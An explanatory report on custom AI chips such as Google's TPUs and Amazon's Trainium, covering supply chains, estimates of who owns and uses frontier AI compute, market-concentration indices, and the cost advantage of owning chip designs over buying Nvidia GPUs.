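# Custom AI chips, market concentration and safety

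## What are custom accelerators, and what does it mean to own them?

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the matrix arithmetic of artificial intelligence much faster than an ordinary processor can. Most accelerators come from Nvidia, an American company that sells them on the open market and had about 70 per cent of the market in the spring of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Since the mid-2010s some of Nvidia's largest customers have also been designing their own. Google has the TPU (tensor processing unit), Amazon has Trainium, Microsoft has Maia and Meta has MTIA. The industry calls these chips custom accelerators, or ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), and calls Nvidia's kind merchant accelerators. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also rent out computing power, and some of their biggest customers train AI models that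 compete with those of the company they rent from. This interests both competition authorities and people who worry about AI safety, for different reasons.

### What the chip does

A large AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's Ergo model has 1.1 trillion weights, of which about 55 billion are active at any one step. Running a model means multiplying large tables of weights (matrices) by other numbers that represent the text so far, many times for every word it produces. An ordinary processor does relatively few of these multiplications at a time, while an accelerator has grids of simple multiplying units that all work at once. The grid in Google's recent TPUs is 256 by 256, or 65,536 units. Each unit passes its numbers to its neighbour, so the chip can fetch a number from memory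 once and use it many times.

Makers advertise the peak speed of this arithmetic, usually for numbers eight binary digits long. Chips can process such short numbers faster, and models tolerate the lost precision well. Ironwood, the seventh generation of TPU, peaks at 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against roughly 5,000 trillion for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Users rarely get this peak speed, because the grid sits idle whenever data arrive late. An accelerator therefore needs very fast memory close by. It also needs fast links to other accelerators, because training a frontier model takes many chips. Google joins up to 9,216 Ironwoods into one "pod".

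Training a model (adjusting its weights) and inference (running the finished model for users) place different demands on hardware. For this reason, Google split its eighth generation of TPUs into two chips in April 2026. Vahdat, the company's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, explains in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that TPU 8t has more computing throughput and more bandwidth between chips, for training, while TPU 8i has more memory bandwidth, for inference that has to be fast. Each chip can do the other's job, but less efficiently.

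### Custom and merchant chips

Nvidia has to guess what thousands of buyers will want, while Google's chip designers can ask their colleagues who build Gemini, Google's family of models. Vahdat writes that the designers sized the on-chip memory in TPU 8i to fit what reasoning models need in daily service. An off-the-shelf chip may have slightly more or less memory than a given model needs, and either mismatch adds to the buyer's costs.

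The two kinds also used to differ in who could buy them. Anyone with enough money and a place in the queue could own an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit, named for the chips' first use in video games). Google kept its TPUs in its own buildings and only rented out time on them. As late as April 2026, ServeTheHome, a hardware review site, described TPUs as chips mainly for Google's own infrastructure and its cloud, but by October that was out of date. Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* that Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told investors that Google now installs TPU systems in customers' own data centres and has agreements to offer them through Oracle and a smaller firm, Crux AI. Kurian counted over 100 significant TPU customers. Amazon plans to start selling Trainium3 outside its own cloud in 2027. Both chips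 are still custom accelerators in the sense used here, because each comes from a firm that also uses it heavily, but the term now describes where a chip comes from better than who can buy it.

A company that can buy a chip may still struggle to use it well. Nvidia's CUDA software and the free libraries around it let most AI programs run on its GPUs with little extra work. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) write in *TPUv7* that the TPU's software is harder for outsiders to use because Google has kept its best internal tools to itself. They add that this mostly hurts small customers. By contrast, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, employs former Google compiler engineers and can write its own low-level code.

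### How a TPU comes into being

Google's engineers decide what a TPU should compute and how thousands of the chips should connect. Google then hires other companies to turn that plan into a layout a factory can print, including the circuits that move data on and off the chip. Broadcom, an American chip company, was its only partner for this work from 2015 until the Taiwanese firm MediaTek joined for the eighth generation, Tom's Hardware reported in April 2026. Broadcom worked on TPU 8t and MediaTek on TPU 8i, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom and pays a hefty margin for them. Patel and colleagues estimate that this margin is much smaller than Nvidia's, which applies to the whole server, including the processors, memory and cabling around the GPU. Broadcom and Marvell, which has worked on Trainium and Maia, together have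 roughly 95 per cent of the co-design market.

TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, owns the factory that makes Google's TPUs. Reports differ on which process it uses for the eighth generation. Tom's Hardware reports the 3-nanometre family, and The Next Web the newer 2-nanometre one. Each TPU 8t package contains two pieces of silicon that compute, a small one that handles input and output, and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, each twelve layers tall. Google buys the memory, almost all of which comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC then mounts the pieces side by side on a common base, a step known as CoWoS packaging.

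That last step, packaging, now limits supply more than any other. TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from around 70,000 wafers a month in 2025 to 120,000 or more in 2026, but Tom's Hardware still judged it a harder limit than the printing of the chips. Nvidia had secured about 60 per cent of the allocation, Broadcom about 15 per cent for all its customers, and AMD, the other large merchant designer, about 11 per cent. So a company that designs its own accelerator avoids Nvidia's prices but still depends on TSMC's packaging capacity, most of which Nvidia has already secured.

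Finished chips are mounted on boards, which go into racks in a data centre with cooling, optical networking and a large electricity supply. Patel and colleagues name power as Google's main bottleneck in late 2025, and attribute part of it to the company's slow contracting, since a first contract with a new data-centre supplier could take up to three years to sign. To get round this, Google had Fluidstack, a small, fast-moving firm that rents out computing power, lease the sites instead, and guaranteed its rent. Google Cloud then rents out the machines by the chip-hour, along with the software that runs on them.

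### Four things a company can own

A company that "owns its chips" may own the design, the physical machines, the cloud service that rents them out, or the models that run on them. A firm that covers several of these stages is vertically integrated, but different firms often own different stages. OpenAI designed its new inference chip, Jalapeño, and The Decoder reports that Microsoft will probably buy 40 per cent of the output. Microsoft designed Maia 200 and runs it in its own buildings, partly to serve OpenAI's models. In October 2025 Anthropic committed to up to a million of Google's Ironwood chips. Patel and colleagues estimate that it was to buy 400,000 of them outright, as finished racks from Broadcom, and rent the other 600,000 from Google Cloud.

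Each kind of ownership gives a company a different power. A company that owns the chip design decides what the next generation will be good at and avoids paying a merchant designer's margin. Owning the machines lets a company decide who can use them today, and running a cloud business also gives it influence over other companies' prices, capacity and place in the queue. Users ultimately pay for the model, and cloud providers compete with their own customers to supply it. The table shows where eight companies stood in late 2026.

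| Company | Accelerator design | Physical chips | Cloud that rents out compute | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU | Large fleet of TPUs and Nvidia GPUs; also sells TPU systems | Google Cloud | Gemini |
| Amazon | Trainium | Large fleet of Trainium and Nvidia GPUs | Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Ergo and others |
| Microsoft | Maia | Large fleet, mostly merchant chips | Azure | MAI models; also serves OpenAI's |
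| Meta | MTIA | Large fleet of Nvidia GPUs and MTIA | No general cloud service | Llama and its successors |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño, with Broadcom | Relies mainly on partners' machines | None; sells access to models | GPT |
| Anthropic | Planned | Buys some TPUs, rents most of its compute | None; sells access to models | Claude |
| SpaceXAI | None in service | Large fleet of Nvidia GPUs | No general cloud service | Grok |
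| Nvidia | The leading merchant GPUs | Sells nearly all it produces | Small | Nemotron, open models |

Google, Amazon and Microsoft have an entry in every column. All three are hyperscalers, the handful of largest data-centre owners (Meta is another, and most counts add Oracle). Google is the furthest along. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues ranked its Gemini 3, which was trained entirely on TPUs, among the two best models in the world. Amazon's Ergo is much newer, and Xie and colleagues call its architecture very conservative.

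### The chip programmes so far

Google was the first to start. In 2013 it calculated that using AI at any scale would force it to double its data centres, so it began work on a more economical chip instead. The chip, called the TPU, went into production in 2016, and cloud customers could rent it from 2018. For years TPUs mainly ran recommendation models, which rank search results and advertisements. These need less arithmetic for every byte they move than language models do, so the specifications of early TPUs looked weak beside those of Nvidia's chips. Google changed its designs once language models became dominant, and Ironwood, announced in April 2025, nearly closed the gap. In July 2026 Google's chief executive listed TPU 8t and 8i, alongside Nvidia's latest chips, among the accelerators Google's cloud offers (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

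Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer, in 2015 and announced the first Trainium in 2020. By December 2025, when Trainium3 went on general release, AWS had deployed more than a million Trainium chips, about half of them in one Indiana project for Anthropic. That month Amazon also moved Annapurna out of AWS into a separate organisation that reports to the chief executive. Xie and colleagues trace the plan for outside sales to this change. In May 2026 Tom's Hardware expected Trainium4 around the turn of the year, but Matt Garman, who runs AWS, said at the company's conference in December that the first production systems would arrive in the second half of 2027. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) covers the speech, in which Garman also promised 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years.

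Microsoft and Meta started later and are less far along. Microsoft announced Maia 100 in 2023 but never used it to run AI services at scale. The design reportedly suited image processing better than the language models that followed. Maia 200 went into service in January 2026, about six months late, after OpenAI had asked for design changes and members of the chip team had left. It now runs OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and some of Microsoft's office assistants. Meta first showed MTIA in 2023 and uses hundreds of thousands of the chips for inference on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026 it announced four more generations, due by the end of 2027. Meta says these will not replace Nvidia's GPUs, which it uses to train its largest models.

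Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the strongest available, have only recently started designing their own chips. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom agreed on 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI, with the first racks due in the second half of 2026 and the last by the end of 2029 (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's Jalapeño chip followed in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) reports that it took nine months to go from first design to handover for manufacture, credits its own models with some of the speed, and planned first deployment by the end of the year. Anthropic confirmed in August 2026 that it would design a chip alongside its future models, and SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) reports that it was still hiring the team. A month earlier, Anthropic had been talking to Samsung about manufacture but had not committed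 to a design, according to Constantin's *Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip* (2026).

Money and talent do not guarantee that a custom chip project will succeed. Tesla, the carmaker that Elon Musk runs alongside SpaceXAI, spent years on a training chip called Dojo, then disbanded the team in August 2025 and kept training its models on Nvidia hardware.

### Units, and two questions

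Analysts often compare chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak 8-bit speed of an Nvidia H100, a GPU from 2022 that manages just under 2,000 trillion operations a second. An Ironwood counts as about 2.3 H100e and a Trainium3 as about 1.3. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, so two fleets with the same H100e count can do quite different amounts of work. Patel and colleagues use 30 per cent of peak as a rule of thumb for what Nvidia GPUs deliver in training, and believe that skilled users get a larger fraction from TPUs. Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the full cost of running a chip for an hour, including its purchase price, power, building and networking. The claimed advantage of custom chips is more in TCO than in speed.

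Concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold most of a market or resource. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage shares. Ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopolist scores 10,000. Nvidia's 70 per cent share of the chip market contributes 4,900 by itself. The result depends heavily on which shares are measured. Each TPU that displaces an Nvidia GPU makes chip sales less concentrated, but it may make the ownership of computing power more concentrated if it goes into a Google data centre.

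Entrenchment is a narrower idea, meaning a lead that persists because rivals cannot get the means to challenge it, however good their products are. If Google leads because its chips and models are better, and a competitor with a better idea could still get the chips, power and money to overtake it, Google is merely ahead. The first dispute is whether owning chips and clouds entrenches the current leaders. Owners have cheaper compute and priority access to it, and they can influence what their rivals get. Yet Anthropic owned neither a chip design nor a cloud when Patel and colleagues placed its Claude Opus 4.5 beside Gemini 3 at the top, and most of the machines behind Claude were Google's and Amazon's.

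The other dispute is over safety, and it would remain even if everyone agreed about entrenchment. Some people think frontier AI is safer when only a few companies develop it, because governments have fewer companies to watch and the companies have less reason to rush. Others expect a small group to race just as hard, share the same weaknesses, and gather private power that nobody outside could check.

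## How concentrated is the compute behind frontier AI?

No company has to publish how many AI chips it owns, and few do. The best public figures are estimates from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, based on chip sales, company statements and its own study of large data centres. It publishes separate estimates of who owns the chips and who uses them. The two differ greatly, and it is easy to quote ownership figures when the question is about use.

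### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. Google is the largest owner, with the equivalent of around 5 million Nvidia H100 GPUs, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs account for almost 4 million of Google's 5 million (the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million). The other four companies have bought mostly Nvidia GPUs. All Chinese companies together held just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

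Epoch AI divides chip makers' reported revenue by estimated prices per chip, then allocates the resulting number of chips among buyers. Through 2025, it assigns every TPU to Google and every Trainium to Amazon. Nvidia says only that its four or five largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, so Epoch AI combined that figure with analysts' estimates and each company's capital spending. It estimated that Microsoft accounted for 21 per cent of that revenue in 2025, Meta about 13, Amazon and Google about 9 each, and Oracle 7 or 8. Big buyers also get a discount, so their share of the chips is a little larger than their share of the revenue. If they make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount of *d*, they receive (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as their spending suggests. With half the market and a 10 per cent discount, that is 0.95/0.90, or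 about 1.06.

Epoch AI runs this calculation many times, each time drawing new values for the uncertain inputs, and reports the median and the range containing the middle 90 per cent of results. It warns that two companies' ranges can overlap even when one company almost certainly has more compute. Both companies' figures depend on the same estimate of Nvidia's total sales, so if one is too high, the other probably is too.

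The evidence is weakest for Oracle, which few analysts covered before 2025, and for AMD, because estimates of its sales to individual customers are mostly guesswork. Epoch AI also leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, which are far less numerous than TPUs or Trainium. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled hardware. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips were smuggled into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. The top of that range would raise the Chinese share from about 5 per cent to about 13 per cent. It would not lower the hyperscalers' estimates, since Epoch AI assumes that the smugglers bought mostly through server assemblers and smaller clouds.

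The totals also change when Epoch AI revises its model. In an earlier post, Epoch AI estimated that the same five companies had about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from about 60 per cent at the start of 2024. The estimated share differs by three or four points between versions, but both show a rise of seven or eight points over the two years, so the rise is better established than the exact share.

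There is no comparable figure for 2026 yet. Epoch AI left out the first quarter because the data were not final. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60-odd large sites Epoch AI tracks hold about 12 million H100e, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed compute. That implies a total of about 44 million H100e in July 2026, up from about 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

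Google's quarter of the world total also depends on counting every TPU as Google's, which stopped being accurate in 2026. Anthropic placed $21 billion of TPU orders with Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI reads Broadcom's statements as a plan to deliver one gigawatt of chips during 2026, or roughly 600,000 Ironwoods (Patel and colleagues had expected 400,000). Anthropic would then own 10 to 20 per cent of the year's TPU output. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, by You, puts shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 TPUs, with twice the computing power of the previous quarter's. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, expects Anthropic to be its largest custom-chip customer in 2027, ahead of Google, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. So TPUs may well gain share while Google's own share of compute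 falls.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use, and Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, gets only part of Google's hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five frontier developers had for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (million H100e) | 90% interval | Main owners of the machines |
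|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceXAI |

CoreWeave, in the first row, is the largest of the newer companies whose whole business is renting out AI compute.

The estimates differ a lot in quality. The one for OpenAI is among the firmest, because the company has disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts watts into chips by assuming that OpenAI's additions each year matched the mix of GPUs Nvidia was selling a few months earlier. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts and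 counts as one H100 equivalent (H100e), while a newer GB200 draws about 2,090 watts and counts as 2.5. A second method, which starts from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud compute in 2025, gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the first method's result.

The main evidence for Anthropic's compute is a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in that number, and the number doesn't fit reported spending well. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was about 42 per cent of OpenAI's, but the memo gives it about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. This may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for each chip. Raising the assumed share of Trainium2 in Anthropic's fleet from 20 to 80 per cent lowers the estimate only from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

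The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide for a different reason, which is that outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, but that half includes business customers' use of Gemini, and the other half includes the systems that rank search results and advertisements. Epoch AI also counts compute differently for OpenAI and Anthropic. When a cloud company serves Claude to its own customers, Epoch AI counts the compute as Anthropic's, because Anthropic pays for it. It leaves out the equivalent compute for OpenAI, because OpenAI did not pay for it. Epoch AI thinks this choice could change either figure by 10 to 25 per cent.

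The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. What share of the world's compute that represents depends on how many chips were running, which is fewer than the number sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold. That gives about 16 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025, of which the five labs used 38 per cent. A two-quarter delay gives 12 million and a share of 51 per cent. Epoch AI concluded that the five probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller model developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and recommendation, video, biology and robotics.

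### One index, two answers

Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Since 2023, the US competition agencies have treated a market with an HHI above 1,800 as highly concentrated. The threshold was 2,500 from 2010 until then (Akimitsu 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

The table gives the index for the five developers twice, calculated first from each one's share of their combined compute and then from its share of the 16 million H100e in operation.

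| Developer | Share of the five (%) | Squared | Share of world compute (%) | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4 | 809 | 10.9 | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8 | 668 | 9.9 | 98 |
| Anthropic | 19.4 | 377 | 7.4 | 55 |
| Meta | 16.3 | 264 | 6.2 | 39 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0 | 101 | 3.8 | 15 |
| **HHI** | | **about 2,220** | | **about 325** |

Depending on how the market is defined, the same five companies look like a market of four or five equal firms or one of about thirty. Counting only these five gives the higher score on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, above the current US threshold of 1,800 for a highly concentrated market but below the old one of 2,500. That score reflects the definition more than the data, because a market of five firms always scores at least 2,000, however evenly they share it. Epoch AI chose the five because they are the American developers with the most compute,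 and it has not yet covered the leading Chinese ones.

The lower figure understates concentration because it treats all other users as tiny. If ten equal users accounted for the remaining 62 per cent, they would add about 380 points and bring the total to roughly 700, which is still low.

Ownership falls in between. Google owns a quarter of the total, which adds 625 points to the index. Meta owns 2.3 million H100e, a little over a tenth of the total, which adds about 130. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle share about 35 per cent. If they split it evenly, the index would be near 1,150. The most uneven split that still left Google the largest owner would put it near 1,500. The smaller owners would add perhaps another hundred points.

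Economists define a market by what buyers could switch to. A frontier developer cannot train a large model on chips scattered among a thousand small owners, or on the machines that rank posts on Instagram, so the figure of 16 million H100e overstates its options. But developers can sometimes rent whole data centres from competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a site of about 300,000 H100e that xAI (now SpaceXAI) had built for its own models, plus part of a second site. The price was up to $15 billion a year, almost as much as OpenAI spent on compute in 2025, so such compute may be available only at a large premium. Ownership figures are the right measure of which companies could refuse a developer compute, while figures for use are better for estimating how many companies can build a frontier model.

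Concentration in the use of compute may not stay low for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of operating compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, they start from 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their combined share then doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent in five. If they split that share equally, the two firms would score 3,200 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The illustration assumes that chip makers and investors can keep up, and Epoch AI doubts that they can without a large acceleration in economic growth.

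### Concentration along the supply chain

Akimitsu applies the same index to the layers beneath clouds and models, using 2025 market shares for most layers and a July 2026 snapshot for model usage.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% (largest developer) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
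| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 |
| AI accelerators | 86% (one firm) | none given, but at least 7,400 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | 100% (ASML, a Dutch company) | about 10,000 |

Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on the least concentrated layers. The general pattern is convincing, because the cloud figure could double and still fall well short of the memory figure. But the two lowest figures, for cloud and model usage, are the least reliable. The cloud index uses revenue from all cloud services, including ordinary web hosting and databases, as a stand-in for AI compute. The model usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many companies' models. Chinese models that anyone can download made up about 66 per cent of activity there, so the figure cannot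 represent a market in which OpenAI alone serves around a billion people. An index limited to compute on the scale a frontier developer needs, or to paid use of the strongest models, would probably be higher.

The figure in the accelerator row also depends on what one counts. Nvidia has 86 per cent in Akimitsu's table and about 70 per cent in a spring 2026 estimate by Tom's Hardware. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson attributes just over 60 per cent of all AI computing power to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia charges more for a given amount of computing, so its share of revenue should exceed its share of compute.

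Packaging and memory differ from the layers above them because a newcomer with its own chip design still needs both, and a problem at one packaging supplier would affect nearly every developer at once.

### Peak speed and changes at the top

Epoch AI considers H100 equivalents (H100e) a fair guide to training, where arithmetic is usually the limit, but a poorer one to inference. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, therefore also compares chips by their memory and by how fast they exchange data. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The choice of measure also affects companies' shares. If Patel and colleagues are right about how much performance skilled users get out of TPUs,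 Google's quarter share understates its position.

A share at one date also doesn't show whether a lead will last. Akimitsu repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's caution that concentration can rise simply because efficient firms win customers, so the reason for the rise matters. One partial test is whether the leaders have changed, and since 2023 they have. That year every other developer was trying to match OpenAI's GPT-4. In November 2025 Patel and colleagues ranked Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the top. A year later, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the two highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The two rankings use different methods, so the exact order is uncertain, but Google seems to have fallen out of the top two while owning more compute than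 anyone else.

Other owners of compute have done worse. At the end of 2025 Meta owned more compute than OpenAI used, but in May 2026 Epoch AI described Meta as spending heavily to catch up. Microsoft and Amazon are also among the four largest owners, but Epoch AI judges their in-house AI groups to be well behind Google's and Meta's.

Anthropic has been closing the gap in compute with OpenAI, though it owns little of the compute it uses. At the end of 2024 it had about 0.21 million H100e, a little over half of OpenAI's 0.39 million, and a year later it had about two-thirds as much as OpenAI. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

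The group's membership has changed much less than the order within it. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all building large models before 2023. Elon Musk founded the fifth member, xAI, that year, and it joined the group by building two of the world's largest data centres.

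## How much cheaper is compute for a firm that designs its own chips?

An hour on Google's own chip costs Google a little over half as much as an hour on a comparable Nvidia GPU, according to the most detailed public estimate. A company that rents the chip from Google pays about a quarter more than Google does, but less than it would for Nvidia's. Both figures come from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that employs Patel and colleagues. Google publishes no accounts for its chips, and the few other estimates differ widely.

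### Where the saving comes from

Most of the saving comes from avoiding Nvidia's margin. Patel and colleagues put Nvidia's gross margin, the share of each sale left after the direct cost of making the product, at about 75 per cent. At that margin, hardware that costs $25 to make sells for $100. Broadcom's margin on the TPU is smaller and applies mostly to the silicon. Part of Nvidia's margin pays for its chip designers and programmers, and Google has to pay its own. The SemiAnalysis estimate starts from the price Google pays for finished TPU servers, so the salaries of Google's designers are presumably an extra cost.

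Google's network is also cheaper. Nvidia connects the 72 GPUs in its largest systems through switches. Google connects each Ironwood chip directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges are joined. Short copper cables link the 64 chips within each rack, while optical links between racks pass through switches that steer light with mirrors. This design needs fewer switches and ports, and Google can route around a failed chip in seconds. However, data travelling between distant chips must pass through others on the way.

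The rest comes from fitting the chip to known work. Google has had little need to impress outside buyers with high peak speeds, so it has run its chips more conservatively, accepting lower peak speed for fewer breakdowns. It can also shape its models to suit the chip. Google's Ironwood chip multiplies on a grid 256 units wide and pads anything narrower with zeros. Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) calculate the effect on attention, the step in which a model relates each word to earlier ones, in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*. If the model splits attention into pieces 128 numbers wide, that step can use at most half the grid. At a width of 64, which OpenAI chose for its downloadable gpt-oss models, the limit is a quarter. Nvidia's GPUs multiply in small tiles, so these narrow pieces leave almost none of their capacity unused.

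A company can benefit from a good fit between its models and the chips they run on without owning the chip design. Anthropic trains its own models, so it can choose widths that suit a TPU, while a company that serves models trained by others can't choose the widths.

### The owner's price and the tenant's

In November 2025 Patel and colleagues estimated that an hour on an Ironwood, including power, building and networking, cost Google about 44 per cent less than an hour on a GB200, a server that combines Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia's own CPUs. A cloud customer paid up to 30 per cent less for an hour on an Ironwood than the GB200's cost, and up to 41 per cent less than the cost of the newer GB300. They also estimated that Anthropic, Google's largest TPU customer, paid $1.60 an hour for each rented chip. The other figures in the table are calculated from these.

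| Who bears the cost | Chip | GB200 hour = 100 | Implied dollars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of Nvidia servers | GB300 | about 119 | 2.71 |
| Operator of Nvidia servers | GB200 | 100 | 2.29 |
| Google's cloud tenant | Ironwood | 70 | 1.60 |
| Google | Ironwood | 56 | 1.28 |

Anthropic, which rents TPUs, pays 25 per cent more per hour than Google, which owns them (70 divided by 56), and 30 per cent less than the operator of a GB200. A rival that could get only Nvidia hardware would pay 79 per cent more than Google, so by renting out TPUs, Google cut its cost advantage over Anthropic by about two-thirds. A company that rents its GPUs also pays its cloud provider's margin, so the TPU's cost advantage over rented GPUs is larger still.

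But Google sets the rental price. Patel and colleagues say Anthropic's rate is at the low end of what they had heard, which they would expect for a very large customer that also helps Google improve its hardware and software. If a smaller company paid 85 on the same scale, it would pay 52 per cent more than Google.

The 56 may also understate what a TPU costs Google to use. While customers are waiting for chips, each hour that Google uses an Ironwood for Gemini is an hour it can't rent out, so the real cost is closer to the 70 a tenant would have paid. On this view, owning the design raises Google's profit more than it lowers the cost of its own experiments. Google can still spend that extra profit, which its tenants don't have, on more chips.

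The cost of useful training also depends on how much of its peak speed a chip reaches. Patel and colleagues assume that a GB300 reaches 30 per cent in training. An Ironwood's peak is about 8 per cent lower, but Google's cost per hour is less than half the GB300's, so Google matches the GB300's cost per unit of useful training if its chips reach only about 15 per cent of their peak. A tenant who pays $1.60 an hour breaks even at 19 per cent. If the tenant reaches 40 per cent, as Patel and colleagues think Anthropic can, each unit of useful training costs 52 per cent less than on a GB300 (one minus 19/40). If it reaches 30 per cent, like the GB300, the saving is about 36 per cent. So roughly a third of the 52 per cent saving depends on a guess about how well Anthropic's engineers can use the chips.

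### A measured comparison

Ten months later SemiAnalysis ran its own test. Ibarra and colleagues used its InferenceX benchmark to run Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on Ironwood and on two Nvidia GPUs, the B200 and the newer B300. All three chips used 8-bit numbers. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output (a token is a word or a piece of one). They measured how many tokens each chip processed per second, then divided its estimated hourly cost by that speed. For Ironwood they used what an outside company would pay to buy and run the systems itself.

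When each user received 100 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.181 on the Ironwood TPU, $0.222 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.276 on its B300. The TPU was therefore 19 per cent cheaper than the B200 and 34 per cent cheaper than the B300. The published figures imply that the TPU processed about 14 per cent fewer tokens an hour than the B200 at this setting, but cost about $1.21 an hour against $1.73.

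The TPU did best when many users shared each chip and each user got only 20 tokens a second. Under those conditions it processed 9,364 tokens a second, about 5 per cent more than either GPU, and gave 50 per cent more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96 per cent more than the B300. But the first word of a reply took 5.4 seconds on average, compared with 3.8 on the B200 and 2.4 on the B300. The B200 was cheaper than the TPU over one narrow range, around a median response time of 30 seconds.

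Nvidia's chips also do more work per dollar in two common set-ups. The first is 4-bit arithmetic, which is faster but slightly degrades a model's answers. Ironwood has no circuits for it, so a company that accepts the loss gets cheaper tokens from Nvidia. The newer TPU 8i has these circuits. The second is disaggregated serving, in which one group of chips reads the prompt and another writes the reply, so that a company can tune each group for its job. Google has served Gemini this way for years, but had not finished the version for outside customers at the time of the comparison. Ibarra and colleagues therefore compared a GB300 system that used the technique with TPUs that did not. At middling response times, the GB300 did about 30 per cent more work per dollar. Ibarra and colleagues expect the gap to close within months.

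The same test gives a second estimate of the owner's cost advantage. Ibarra and colleagues also calculated the result for 20 tokens a second per user at Google's internal cost, which they put at $1.03 per chip-hour. The chip's advantage in tokens per dollar rose from 50.4 to 76.7 per cent over the B200, and from 96.0 to 130.2 per cent over the B300. Both increases imply that the owner gets about 17 per cent more tokens per dollar than an outside buyer (1.767/1.504 and 2.302/1.960 are both about 1.17). The November figure was 25 per cent, but that was for a tenant, who also pays for Google's cloud service.

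Neither number accounts for differences in software. Outsiders were using unfinished software, while Google's engineers have had a decade to tune theirs. Ibarra and colleagues describe one change to how the chip stores data about earlier tokens that raised throughput by 16.5 per cent under one load, about as much as the outside buyer loses on price. This suggests that an outsider without good TPU engineers is much more than 17 per cent behind Google, but that Anthropic, which writes its own low-level code, is not.

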